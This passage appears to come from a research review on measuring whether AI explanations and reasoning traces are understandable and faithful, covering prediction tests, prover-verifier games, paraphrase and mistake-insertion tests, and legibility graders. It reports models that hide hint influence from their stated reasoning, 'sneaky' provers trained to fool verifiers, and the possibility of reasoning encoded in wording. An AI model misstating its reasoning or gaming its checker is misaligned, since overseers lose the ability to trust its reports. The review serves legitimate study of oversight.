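Another weakness of ratings is that people are poor judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their method. Participants first rated how well they understood 48 items, including zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities.

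Later studies have found the illusion again, including *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024), which had 607 participants. Its cause is less certain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses the suggestion that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. A loan officer might make the same mistake about the bank's model. After reading that a postcode led to a rejection, she knows something useful about when the model rejects applications, and may feel that she also knows how it reaches its decisions.

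Failing to explain one thing seems to make people more modest about their understanding in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments, two of which included a comparison group that explained nothing. People who tried to explain how a zip works then gave lower ratings of their understanding of other things, such as how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual account, that trying to explain a zip reveals gaps in what you know about zips. If so, a fall in someone's rating isn't a precise measure of what they don't know about the item they tried to explain.

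Explanations may also make people overconfident. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners who watch something being explained are particularly likely to overestimate how much they understood. They follow what they can see and assume they have grasped the underlying mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as people get more of their answers from search engines and AI, partly because they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Even when a reader finds an explanation perfectly clear, it should therefore count as understood only once they can use it, for example to predict the model's next decision.

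### Understandable to whom

All of these findings come from particular readers doing particular tasks, which raises an objection to calling any format understandable in itself. If understanding always depends on the reader, as with the chess diagram, then calling rule lists, programs or English prose "interpretable" is incomplete without saying who will read them.

Comparisons of formats partly support the objection. Lage and colleagues mention one study in which people preferred decision trees to tables when playing games, and another in which people assessing credit preferred tables and were more accurate with them. Endress (2022), in *In defense of epicycles*, argues more broadly that the formal complexity of an idea is generally unrelated to how easily people learn and use it. That ease, he says, depends on the concepts and mental operations they already have.

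The reader's purpose matters as much as their knowledge. Miller describes experiments by Vasilyeva and colleagues that gave participants different tasks involving living things, such as finding out what caused a trait or sorting organisms into groups. Participants preferred the kind of explanation that suited their task. Similarly, a loan applicant assessed by a model needs to know what to change to get the loan, while an engineer repairing that model needs to know where in the network the applicant's postcode has its effect. Even an accurate explanation that helps one of them could be useless to the other.

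Developers are poor judges of what other people will understand because they know too much about their own systems. Miller and colleagues call this "the inmates running the asylum", adapting a phrase from Cooper. Miller also expects users to need fewer explanations as they get to know a system, and warns that a program that explains every decision without being asked could become distracting.

No format is understandable to everyone, but readers have a lot in common. Hardly anyone could follow a decision tree with 5,000 branching points as easily as one with five. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, 21 effects were statistically significant in tasks about recipes or medicines, and 19 of them clearly went in the same direction in both. The participants were mostly North Americans under 50 who had passed a practice test, so this agreement might not extend to everyone. Still, it suggests that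 some features make an explanation harder for many readers. Researchers can compare formats fairly if they keep the readers and the task the same and report how much practice the readers have had with each format. Practice matters because everyone in the study has been reading prose since childhood, which gives it an advantage.

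## Testing understanding by prediction and use

The most common way to test whether a reader can use an explanation is to ask for predictions. The reader predicts a model's outputs without the explanation and then with it, and the improvement is the explanation's score:

gain = A<sub>with</sub> − A<sub>without</sub>

Here A is the share of predictions that are right. This is a test of simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain possible, because a reader who already predicts well has little room to improve:

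normalized gain = (A<sub>with</sub> − A<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>without</sub>)

Take the bank's loan model again. Suppose readers see the rejected application and predict the model's decisions on 100 similar ones. With hypothetical numbers, the results might look like this:

| Explanation | Right out of 100 | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | – | – |
| Fluent and true (postcode) | 85 | +15 | 0.50 |
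| Awkward and true (postcode) | 84 | +14 | 0.47 |
| Fluent and false (debts) | 60 | −10 | −0.33 |

Prediction tests score an explanation by how well it helps readers predict the model's answers. Awkward phrasing lowers the score only when it leads a reader to a wrong prediction, and fluent phrasing can't make up for a false explanation. Explanations must be usable as well as accurate. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a printout of a model's weights describes the model perfectly but is useless to a person trying to predict its answers.

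The prediction test is limited because it covers only what a model does, not how it does it. When Claude added 36 and 59, it said it had used the method taught in school, but its activations showed that it had used parallel paths. A reader would predict 95 without any explanation, so neither Claude's account nor a true one would improve the prediction. The test is therefore most informative when a model does something readers wouldn't expect.

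### When the explanation gives away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, readers predict the model's output for the same input the explanation describes. An explanation can then succeed just by stating that output. For example, "The model declined the loan because of the applicant's postcode" includes the decision, so readers could predict it equally well if the stated reason were the applicant's debts.

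In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time in the CoS-E dataset and 97% in e-SNLI. This leakage makes it hard to tell whether the rest of an explanation helps, though it isn't a fault in the explanation.

Their correction uses a small language model, T5-Base, as the reader. The reader first tries to predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. Hase and colleagues then work out the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and give the two averages equal weight:

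LAS = ½ (G<sub>leaking</sub> + G<sub>non-leaking</sub>)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and the reader's correct answers on those 80 questions rise from 60 to 76, a gain of 20 percentage points. On the other 20 questions, correct answers fall from 12 to 11, a loss of 5 points. The plain gain over all 100 is 15 points, while the leakage-adjusted score is the average of the two groups' changes, (20 − 5)/2 = 7.5. This adjustment stops the leaking explanations from dominating the result, but it is only partial because the leak still inflates the gain within their group.

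The adjustment changed how the explanations ranked. On commonsense questions, one model that answered first and explained afterwards let the reader predict 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for human explanations of human answers. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones 14.7. Another system, which wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 10.3. Neither word overlap with human explanations nor crowdworkers' ratings tracked these scores. The ratings depended most on whether the explanation gave away the answer.

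### Predicting answers to changed questions

Asking about a different input removes most of this problem. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls the original version forward simulation and this one counterfactual simulation. The reader sees the original question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said it wasn't. The explanation was coherent and gave correct background, but it left readers with a false idea of what GPT-4 would do.

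They score explanations in two ways. Language models write changed questions, and people decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one. Precision is the share of those implied answers that match the model's actual answers:

precision = matching answers / questions with an implied answer

Generality measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

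If an explanation implies answers to six of ten changed questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. If the average similarity between the six questions is 0.3, generality is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions. More general explanations were neither more nor less precise.

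On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Reasoning written before the answer did no better overall than explanations written afterwards. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.39, so noise in the ratings can't explain this. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

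Precision includes no comparison with predictions made without the explanation, so some of the correct predictions might have been right anyway. The choice of changed questions also matters. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether it would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues use this case to argue that changed questions should stay close to the original.

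### How predictive current explanations are

Their own study took questions from real tables of data, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each changed question used another entry from the same table that differed in at most two details, such as age and type of chest pain. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five other language models acted as readers.

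Every model's explanations improved the readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. By subject, the gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a reader who always knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer could have reached only 91%, and the measured gain for that model was 35%.

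About 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether these results depend on models knowing why they answer as they do. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations were better for every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For GPT-5 models, normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could also have given. The small difference is evidence of some self-knowledge,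 while the rest of the benefit suggests that models often use similar criteria and can describe them in general terms.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and models as readers. They used yes/no questions and older models, and made controlled changes to the questions, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds". Participants read about a "robot" and had to predict its answer rather than give their own. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and models. The weaker of two model readers gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger about 15. However, readers could decline to guess, and on one set of questions the weaker model reader scored 40.5% without an explanation, which is below chance for yes/no questions. Part of its gain may therefore come from guessing more often.

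In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result. They looked for surprising behavior in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They collected many such cases, along with changes that made little difference, and asked a reader to predict which changes would matter.

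The reader was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the ones it was predicting. It worked either from the conversation alone or with the help of one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, and results were similar with two other strong readers. The tools' descriptions often included both the feature that mattered and the behavior, but rarely connected them. Descriptions from one tool, the natural language autoencoder, contained an explicit causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

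The two studies are compatible because Karvonen and colleagues chose cases whose causes weren't obvious, used a stronger reader, and tested descriptions of activations instead of models' own explanations. Still, a gain measured with a weak reader may disappear with a strong one that can work out most of the explanation on its own. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behavior. This worked on new kinds of prompts, but training models to explain the behavior in open-ended text gave mixed results.

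### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Readers can also use a text to check an answer. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a much weaker one (the verifier) can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call the goal legibility and measure it by whether a reader can tell right solutions from wrong ones, which takes more than being able to follow the text.

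The training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the prover.
2. The prover practised two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.
3. The new solutions, including the successful tricks, became training examples for the verifier in the next round.

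A prover trained only to convince the verifier could learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. The sneaky role exposes those mistakes so that the verifier can learn from them.

To see whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover had been trained only to get correct answers, people took longer to judge its solutions and found them harder to judge. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained prover. After training with the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the model wrote before either kind of training, and the model solved more problems than it had before training.

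The prover trained in the game still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, keeping about half of the improvement in accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone. To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee use two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. In their test with small models, this got 56.9% of problems right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while their version of the original game got 22.3%. They suggest that their version of the game may have done badly partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing the solution. They did not test with human readers.

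Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than fidelity, because the translator could discard the solver's method and write a different derivation with the same answer. Kirchner and colleagues say that they also test whether a solution is right, not how the model reached it. Both methods therefore train models to write justifications rather than explanations.

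### Finishing what another model started

Another way to test understanding is to have a reader continue the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning trace and asked them to finish the problem. If the trace contains the steps that a weak model needs, the weak model should do better as it sees more of those steps.

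Transfer utility is a weak model's average success rate after seeing different fractions of each reasoning trace. Suppose the model gets 40% of problems right after seeing a quarter of each trace, 55% after half, 70% after three-quarters and 95% after the whole trace. Its average is 65%. The study used steps of 2% instead of 25%. A second score measures how evenly the points where the model first succeeds are spread along the traces. This score is low if the model always first succeeds at the same point, as it would if every trace contained the answer in its first sentence.

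The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 models working on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The two weak models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Some of the results are below, where a length rank of 1 means the shortest traces.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | Transfer rank | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 | 5 |
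| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, but its traces were among the least useful to weak models. The comparison used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so harder problems can't explain this. A more likely explanation is that a strong model can skip steps that a weak one needs. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer scores overall (a correlation of −0.39), and the correlation hardly changed after the researchers allowed for trace length. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking third in accuracy and first in transfer.

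The ranking was similar when Roytburg and colleagues cut off each trace before the answer appeared, and when they changed the weak model. Transfer scores also helped predict how well weak models could check traces for maths and logic problems, but less so for questions that depended on facts. As in the prover-verifier game, success means reaching the correct answer, so a high score is not evidence of fidelity.

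### Rewarding a model when others can follow it

REMUL, the method in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, turns a similar test into a training reward. A "speaker" model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, a. The researchers cut the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each part to three "listener" models, which finish the reasoning themselves. The speaker earns a point whenever a listener reaches the speaker's answer:

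r = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> 1[a<sub>ij</sub> = a]

Here a<sub>ij</sub> is listener i's answer after reading part j, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With three listeners and three parts, the highest reward is 9.

REMUL's listeners have to match the speaker's answer even if it is wrong. The reward therefore tests fidelity more closely than transfer utility does, because a trace that leads to a wrong answer has to make that answer predictable. But a speaker can also earn the full reward for clear but mistaken reasoning, so REMUL adds a separate stage that trains on correct final answers without grading the reasoning.

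To measure fidelity separately, the researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is option A. Whenever the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned it. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on 3,259 logic puzzles:

| Training | Accuracy | Mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers only | 38.3% | 65.7% |
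| Listener agreement only | 28.9% | 70.6% |
| REMUL | 35.7% | 70.1% |

Training for listener agreement alone made the model mention the hint more often but solve the puzzles less accurately. REMUL kept most of the increase in mentions and improved accuracy, though by less than training for correct answers did. The changes are small. The check for mentions searched for certain words, so it can't show whether the model described the hint's influence accurately. Results from hints also may not carry over to other causes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

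### Can models stand in for human readers?

Most of these tests use language models as readers because testing with people is slow and expensive. But a text that helps a model might not help a person, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that models can stand in for people in these tests. Chen and colleagues compared people's and models' judgements about which answers an explanation implied. On the yes/no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the older GPT-3 scored 0.34. On a task about which of two replies people would prefer, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.30, slightly above the 0.27 among people, but both figures are low. In the prover-verifier game, training against a small model also made solutions easier for people to check. This is stronger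 evidence because the researchers measured people's performance.

Hase and colleagues found a larger gap. Three of them took the place of the model reader on 600 examples. Reading the explanation had corrected the model's prediction on 159 of these, but it corrected the human readers' predictions on only 50 of the 159. In many of the other cases, they could already predict the answer without the explanation. People were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. The model reader, T5-Base, is small by current standards, and a newer one might match people better, but a stronger reader isn't necessarily more like a person. Hong and Roth's results show that the size of the gain depends heavily on which reader researchers choose.

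Models and people also have difficulty with different things. Several of the models with high transfer scores wrote very repetitive traces of around 4,000 tokens. A weak model can process such a trace without tiring or losing its place. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, DeepSeek R1's traces were good training material for small models, but people found them demanding to read.

Training makes the problem worse, because a model rewarded for satisfying a particular reader may learn that reader's quirks. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover wrote paragraphs of empty phrases about introducing "useful notations" and then got the arithmetic wrong. A verifier as large as the prover also led to solutions that people found hard to judge. In REMUL, one of the three listeners was the same model the speaker had started from, so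 it may have followed leaps in reasoning that a person would not.

To validate a model as a stand-in for human readers, researchers would need to give people and models the same explanations and prediction tasks, with a comparison group that sees no explanation. The same explanations should help or mislead both people and the model, and the model's predictions should match people's about as often as people's predictions match each other's. If the aim is only to compare explanation formats, it might be enough for people and models to rank the formats in the same order. The people tested should have realistic time limits and come from the group that will use the explanations, such as loan officers or engineers.

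Researchers would also have to repeat the human test after any training that uses the model reader as a judge. Kirchner and colleagues did this for helpful solutions. Their evidence that people also find the sneaky solutions harder to catch comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. All these comparisons between people and models used written explanations or worked solutions. Each format would need its own check, because a language model that predicts as well as a person from a paragraph may do much better from a program or much worse from a diagram.

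## Judging form apart from content

A low score on a prediction test may mean that the explanation is false or that readers couldn't follow it. To find out which, researchers can vary the explanation's truth and wording separately. In the hypothetical loan results, making the fluent, true explanation awkward reduced correct predictions by one out of 100, while making it false reduced them by 25.

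One way to test form apart from content is to keep an explanation's claims but change their form, for example by paraphrasing, translating or reordering them, and then check whether the explanation is still effective. Another is to keep the style and introduce an error. Both methods also work on reasoning traces, where the reader is the model itself and a trace is effective if it leads the model to the right answer.

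### Rewording a trace and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used both designs on a language model with 175 billion weights. They wanted to know whether a model might store useful information in punctuation or word choice, where a human reader would miss it. A language model paraphrased the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, so it couldn't add its own help in answering. The tested model then continued from the paraphrase and answered. The researchers didn't paraphrase whole traces, because the last sentences nearly always give the answer and a paraphrase would repeat it.

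Paraphrasing the reasoning traces hardly changed the model's accuracy across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In a trace about light and sound, for instance, "significantly faster" became "much faster". This suggests that the traces helped because of their content, not their exact wording.

To test content, Lanham and colleagues had a model rewrite one sentence of a trace so that it contained a mistake. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the altered trace changed 24% to 20%, the model then calculated 6%, found that this wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

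The sensitivity score below is roughly the average share of answers that changed, taken over all the places where the mistake could go.

| Questions | Sensitivity to mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
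| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Given these figures, the paraphrase test is more informative for algebra, where the model depended on the content of its trace, than for the easiest science questions. On those questions, the model usually gave the same answer even when its trace contained a mistake. It was hardly using the trace, so a paraphrase could not have made much difference either.

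The mistake test has its own weaknesses. About a fifth of the inserted mistakes may not have been plausible. A model can also correct a mistake in later steps, which leaves its answer unchanged even though it used the trace.

In a third test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, which kept only its length. The dots did not improve accuracy. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapted these tests to score individual traces. Its version of the filler test replaces everything after a given step with filler and counts the replaced steps as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. That rule is harsh because a model that has found the answer by its third step may use the fourth to check it, and an accurate description of that check would still count against the trace.

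### Newer rewording tests

The traces in the 2023 study averaged four sentences, while reasoning models can write thousands of words. If researchers reword such a long trace midway, the model has to continue from text unlike its own. In one exploratory experiment, a reasoning model's accuracy on maths problems fell by 7% when researchers asked it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing. A fall in accuracy after rewording may therefore mean only that the new text disrupted the model's reasoning.

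Training on the reworded text avoids some of this. Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then trained the base version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet learned to reason at length, to write in the paraphrased style. It did almost as well on maths problems as the same base model trained on the original traces. If the original wording had contained a code that the model needed, the model trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The paraphrases could still have preserved a code, for instance in the order of the steps, and the result covers only maths.

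Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, took more care to check that the content stayed the same. They turned each arithmetic trace into a graph, in which a point might stand for "12 + 8 = 20" and lines show which results depend on which. A model then wrote a concise and a wordy version of the trace. An LLM judge and a program that used features of the graph each checked whether the versions were equivalent. Finally, the researchers replaced the numbers with placeholders so that the model being tested couldn't copy the answer, and asked it to finish the problem.

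Accuracy was higher with the wordy versions in 25 of 32 combinations of model and problem set, according to at least one of the two checks. The gains were typically only 1 to 4 percentage points, and many of the individual differences could be chance. Filler of the same length did not help. The size of the effect also depended on which model wrote the wordy version, even when the versions were about equally wordy. So two texts with the same calculations in the same order may still differ in how much they help.

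The effect was three to four times larger when the program decided which versions were equivalent than when the LLM judge did. Whether two versions count as having the same content therefore depends partly on how they are checked. Another problem was that the rewrites were unlike the models' own text. In a pilot, all 335 wordy rewrites began with a token that the models would not have written themselves.

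Wang and Reid therefore ran a second experiment without any rewriting. They had 25 models answer each question many times and paired a short trace with another that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. For 13 reasoning models from various developers, the longer trace made practically no difference on a set of maths problems (−0.5 percentage points). For a family of smaller models trained on DeepSeek R1's traces, it added 1.9 points. Where longer traces did better, the extra text tended to contain checks, such as substituting an answer back into the problem. Extra text that only elaborated or repeated earlier points made no difference in any family of models.

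### Grading legibility and coverage

Rewording tests are slow, so researchers often have an LLM judge grade the text directly. Emmons and colleagues give separate scores for form (legibility) and content (coverage), each from 0 to 4. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps the person who asked the question would need to reach the model's answer.

The prompt to the judge explains the scales with examples about a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. In each example, the model's final answer is 5, which is correct.

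| Reasoning trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| The full derivation from Pythagoras' theorem | 4 | 4 |
| The full derivation in German, for an English question | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, with no mention of the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last step, √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A story in which the numbers appear as clouds | 2 | 2 |
| The full derivation, then an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

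In their prompt, Emmons and colleagues tell the judge not to mark a trace down for wrong turns or unnecessary length. They grade only correct answers to hard problems, because a model might not need its trace on easy problems, and when it fails a hard one, its trace may be confused for reasons unrelated to legibility.

A test of whether the legibility and coverage scores measure different things used deliberately damaged versions of good traces. Changes of form, such as encoding the text, rewriting it in an invented language or swapping words for meaningless ones, cut legibility from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility high. The judge can therefore tell severe damage to form from severe damage to content. Subtler faults, such as an ambiguous pronoun or a misleading emphasis, would be a harder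 test.

Two versions of Gemini 2.5 then graded the traces of five models on four sets of hard problems. The scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility (Pro as judge) | Coverage (Pro as judge) | Legibility (Flash as judge) | Coverage (Flash as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
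| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 |

Coverage scores were usually a little lower than legibility scores. Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step without marking it as a guess, and GPT-OSS sometimes gave a final solution that didn't appear in its trace. The judges found no trace that was mostly unintelligible. Most legibility deductions were for repetition or a convoluted structure, though DeepSeek-R1 also occasionally switched into Chinese.

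High coverage doesn't guarantee fidelity, as the last example in the prompt shows. The trace ends by rejecting the right answer in favour of 2.92, and the model answers 5 anyway, yet the trace gets full marks because it contains the correct derivation. That is reasonable for Emmons and colleagues, who want to help people spot bad reasoning and say that fidelity needs separate tests. They also advise against training models to score well on these scales, since a model could learn to raise its scores without becoming easier to understand.

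Other graders separate form from content less fully. In *CLORE* (2026), judges estimate what percentage of a trace is "illegible or task-irrelevant", so a clear paragraph about the wrong subject counts against a trace as much as gibberish does. The researchers average the results of three judges from different companies, which reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. But all three use the same definition, so a high average could mean either unreadable text or readable digressions.

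### An illegibility result that failed to replicate

Even a sensible grader can mislead if the text it grades isn't typical of the model. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models and reported that three of them (DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ) often wrote traces that mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters, though their final answers were coherent. Claude models were much more legible. The traces became less legible on harder questions, which suggests that people might be least able to follow a model's reasoning when they most need to.

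R1 is an open model, so any company can host it, and researchers often pay one for access. A 2026 research note, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 part of the study with the original code but a different hosting company. In both versions, R1 attempted 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text.

| | Original host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
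|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The new host answered more questions correctly than the original host, especially where the original traces had been least legible. On questions whose original traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the original host's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. A damaged version of R1 that happened to write more clearly should have done worse, so the new host probably wasn't running one. Both companies appear to have used the same compressed format for the model's weights, so compression doesn't explain the difference. The original host most likely set the model up incorrectly.

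Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that some of the paper's claims no longer had good evidence. Jose wrote that the study should have checked how well each host's version of the model performed before grading its traces. Others had also told Jose that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes another failed attempt to reproduce the R1 result and examines the grader more closely. GPT-4o gave consistent scores when it graded the same traces again, so a change in the grader can't explain why the new traces scored better. But different grader models disagreed when they used the same prompt. The graders also gave worse scores to traces that switched language, even when the passage made sense, and to traces in which the model was confused. The worst of the new R1 traces, with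 a score of 5, was a long discussion of a chemistry problem that kept returning to the same uncertainties. It was tedious but readable, whereas the original set had included strings of unrelated words.

Some of the paper's other results may still hold. The reruns didn't cover R1-Zero or QwQ, and Jose suspects, without much confidence, that the QwQ results depend less on the host. One of these results concerns whether a model uses its illegible text. Accuracy fell by 53% when traces were cut off at the point where they became illegible. But cutting a trace off also removes any later legible reasoning and shortens the trace, so form, content and length all change at once. A separate check on QwQ found that more illegible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

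A proper test would replace the illegible passage with a clear one that has the same content, but nobody can write that clear version without knowing what the passage means. Jose also points out that illegible text might be more useful to a model than no text, even if clear reasoning would be more useful still. The better accuracy on the new host doesn't rule this out.

There is also evidence of illegible reasoning from outside this paper. Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that evaluate AI models, have seen phrases such as "parted disclaim marinade" in the reasoning of OpenAI models. The reruns undermine only the claim that R1 often writes this way when it is set up properly.

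### Similar wording, different effects

Legible text has the opposite problem, because readers may wrongly think they can tell which steps mattered. The geometry trace, in which only one of two similar remarks affected the answer, came from a larger study of this problem by Du and colleagues.

They stopped a trace just before a step and let the model finish it 50 times, then did the same from just after the step. The step's effect, which they call its advantage, is

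A = Q − V

where V is the share of continuations from before the step that reached the trace's original answer, and Q is the share from after it. The remark about the coordinates of one point had an A of 0.42, and the remark about the problem setup had an A of 0.

Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate. In the worst case, comparing two sets of 50 reliably detects only differences of about 0.28 or more. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring steps where the rate stayed level and looked for jumps. They counted a step as consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it had changed the rate by more than 0.1. They tested LLM judges on traces from a small Qwen model working on maths problems, and fewer than one in 40 steps in those traces met this standard.

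The judges had to find these few steps from the text alone. Du and colleagues scored how highly each judge ranked the consequential steps, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one. Even a perfect judge could not reach 1 in practice, because the measured effects contain random error. To estimate the best achievable score, or noise ceiling, they used one half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half, which gave roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

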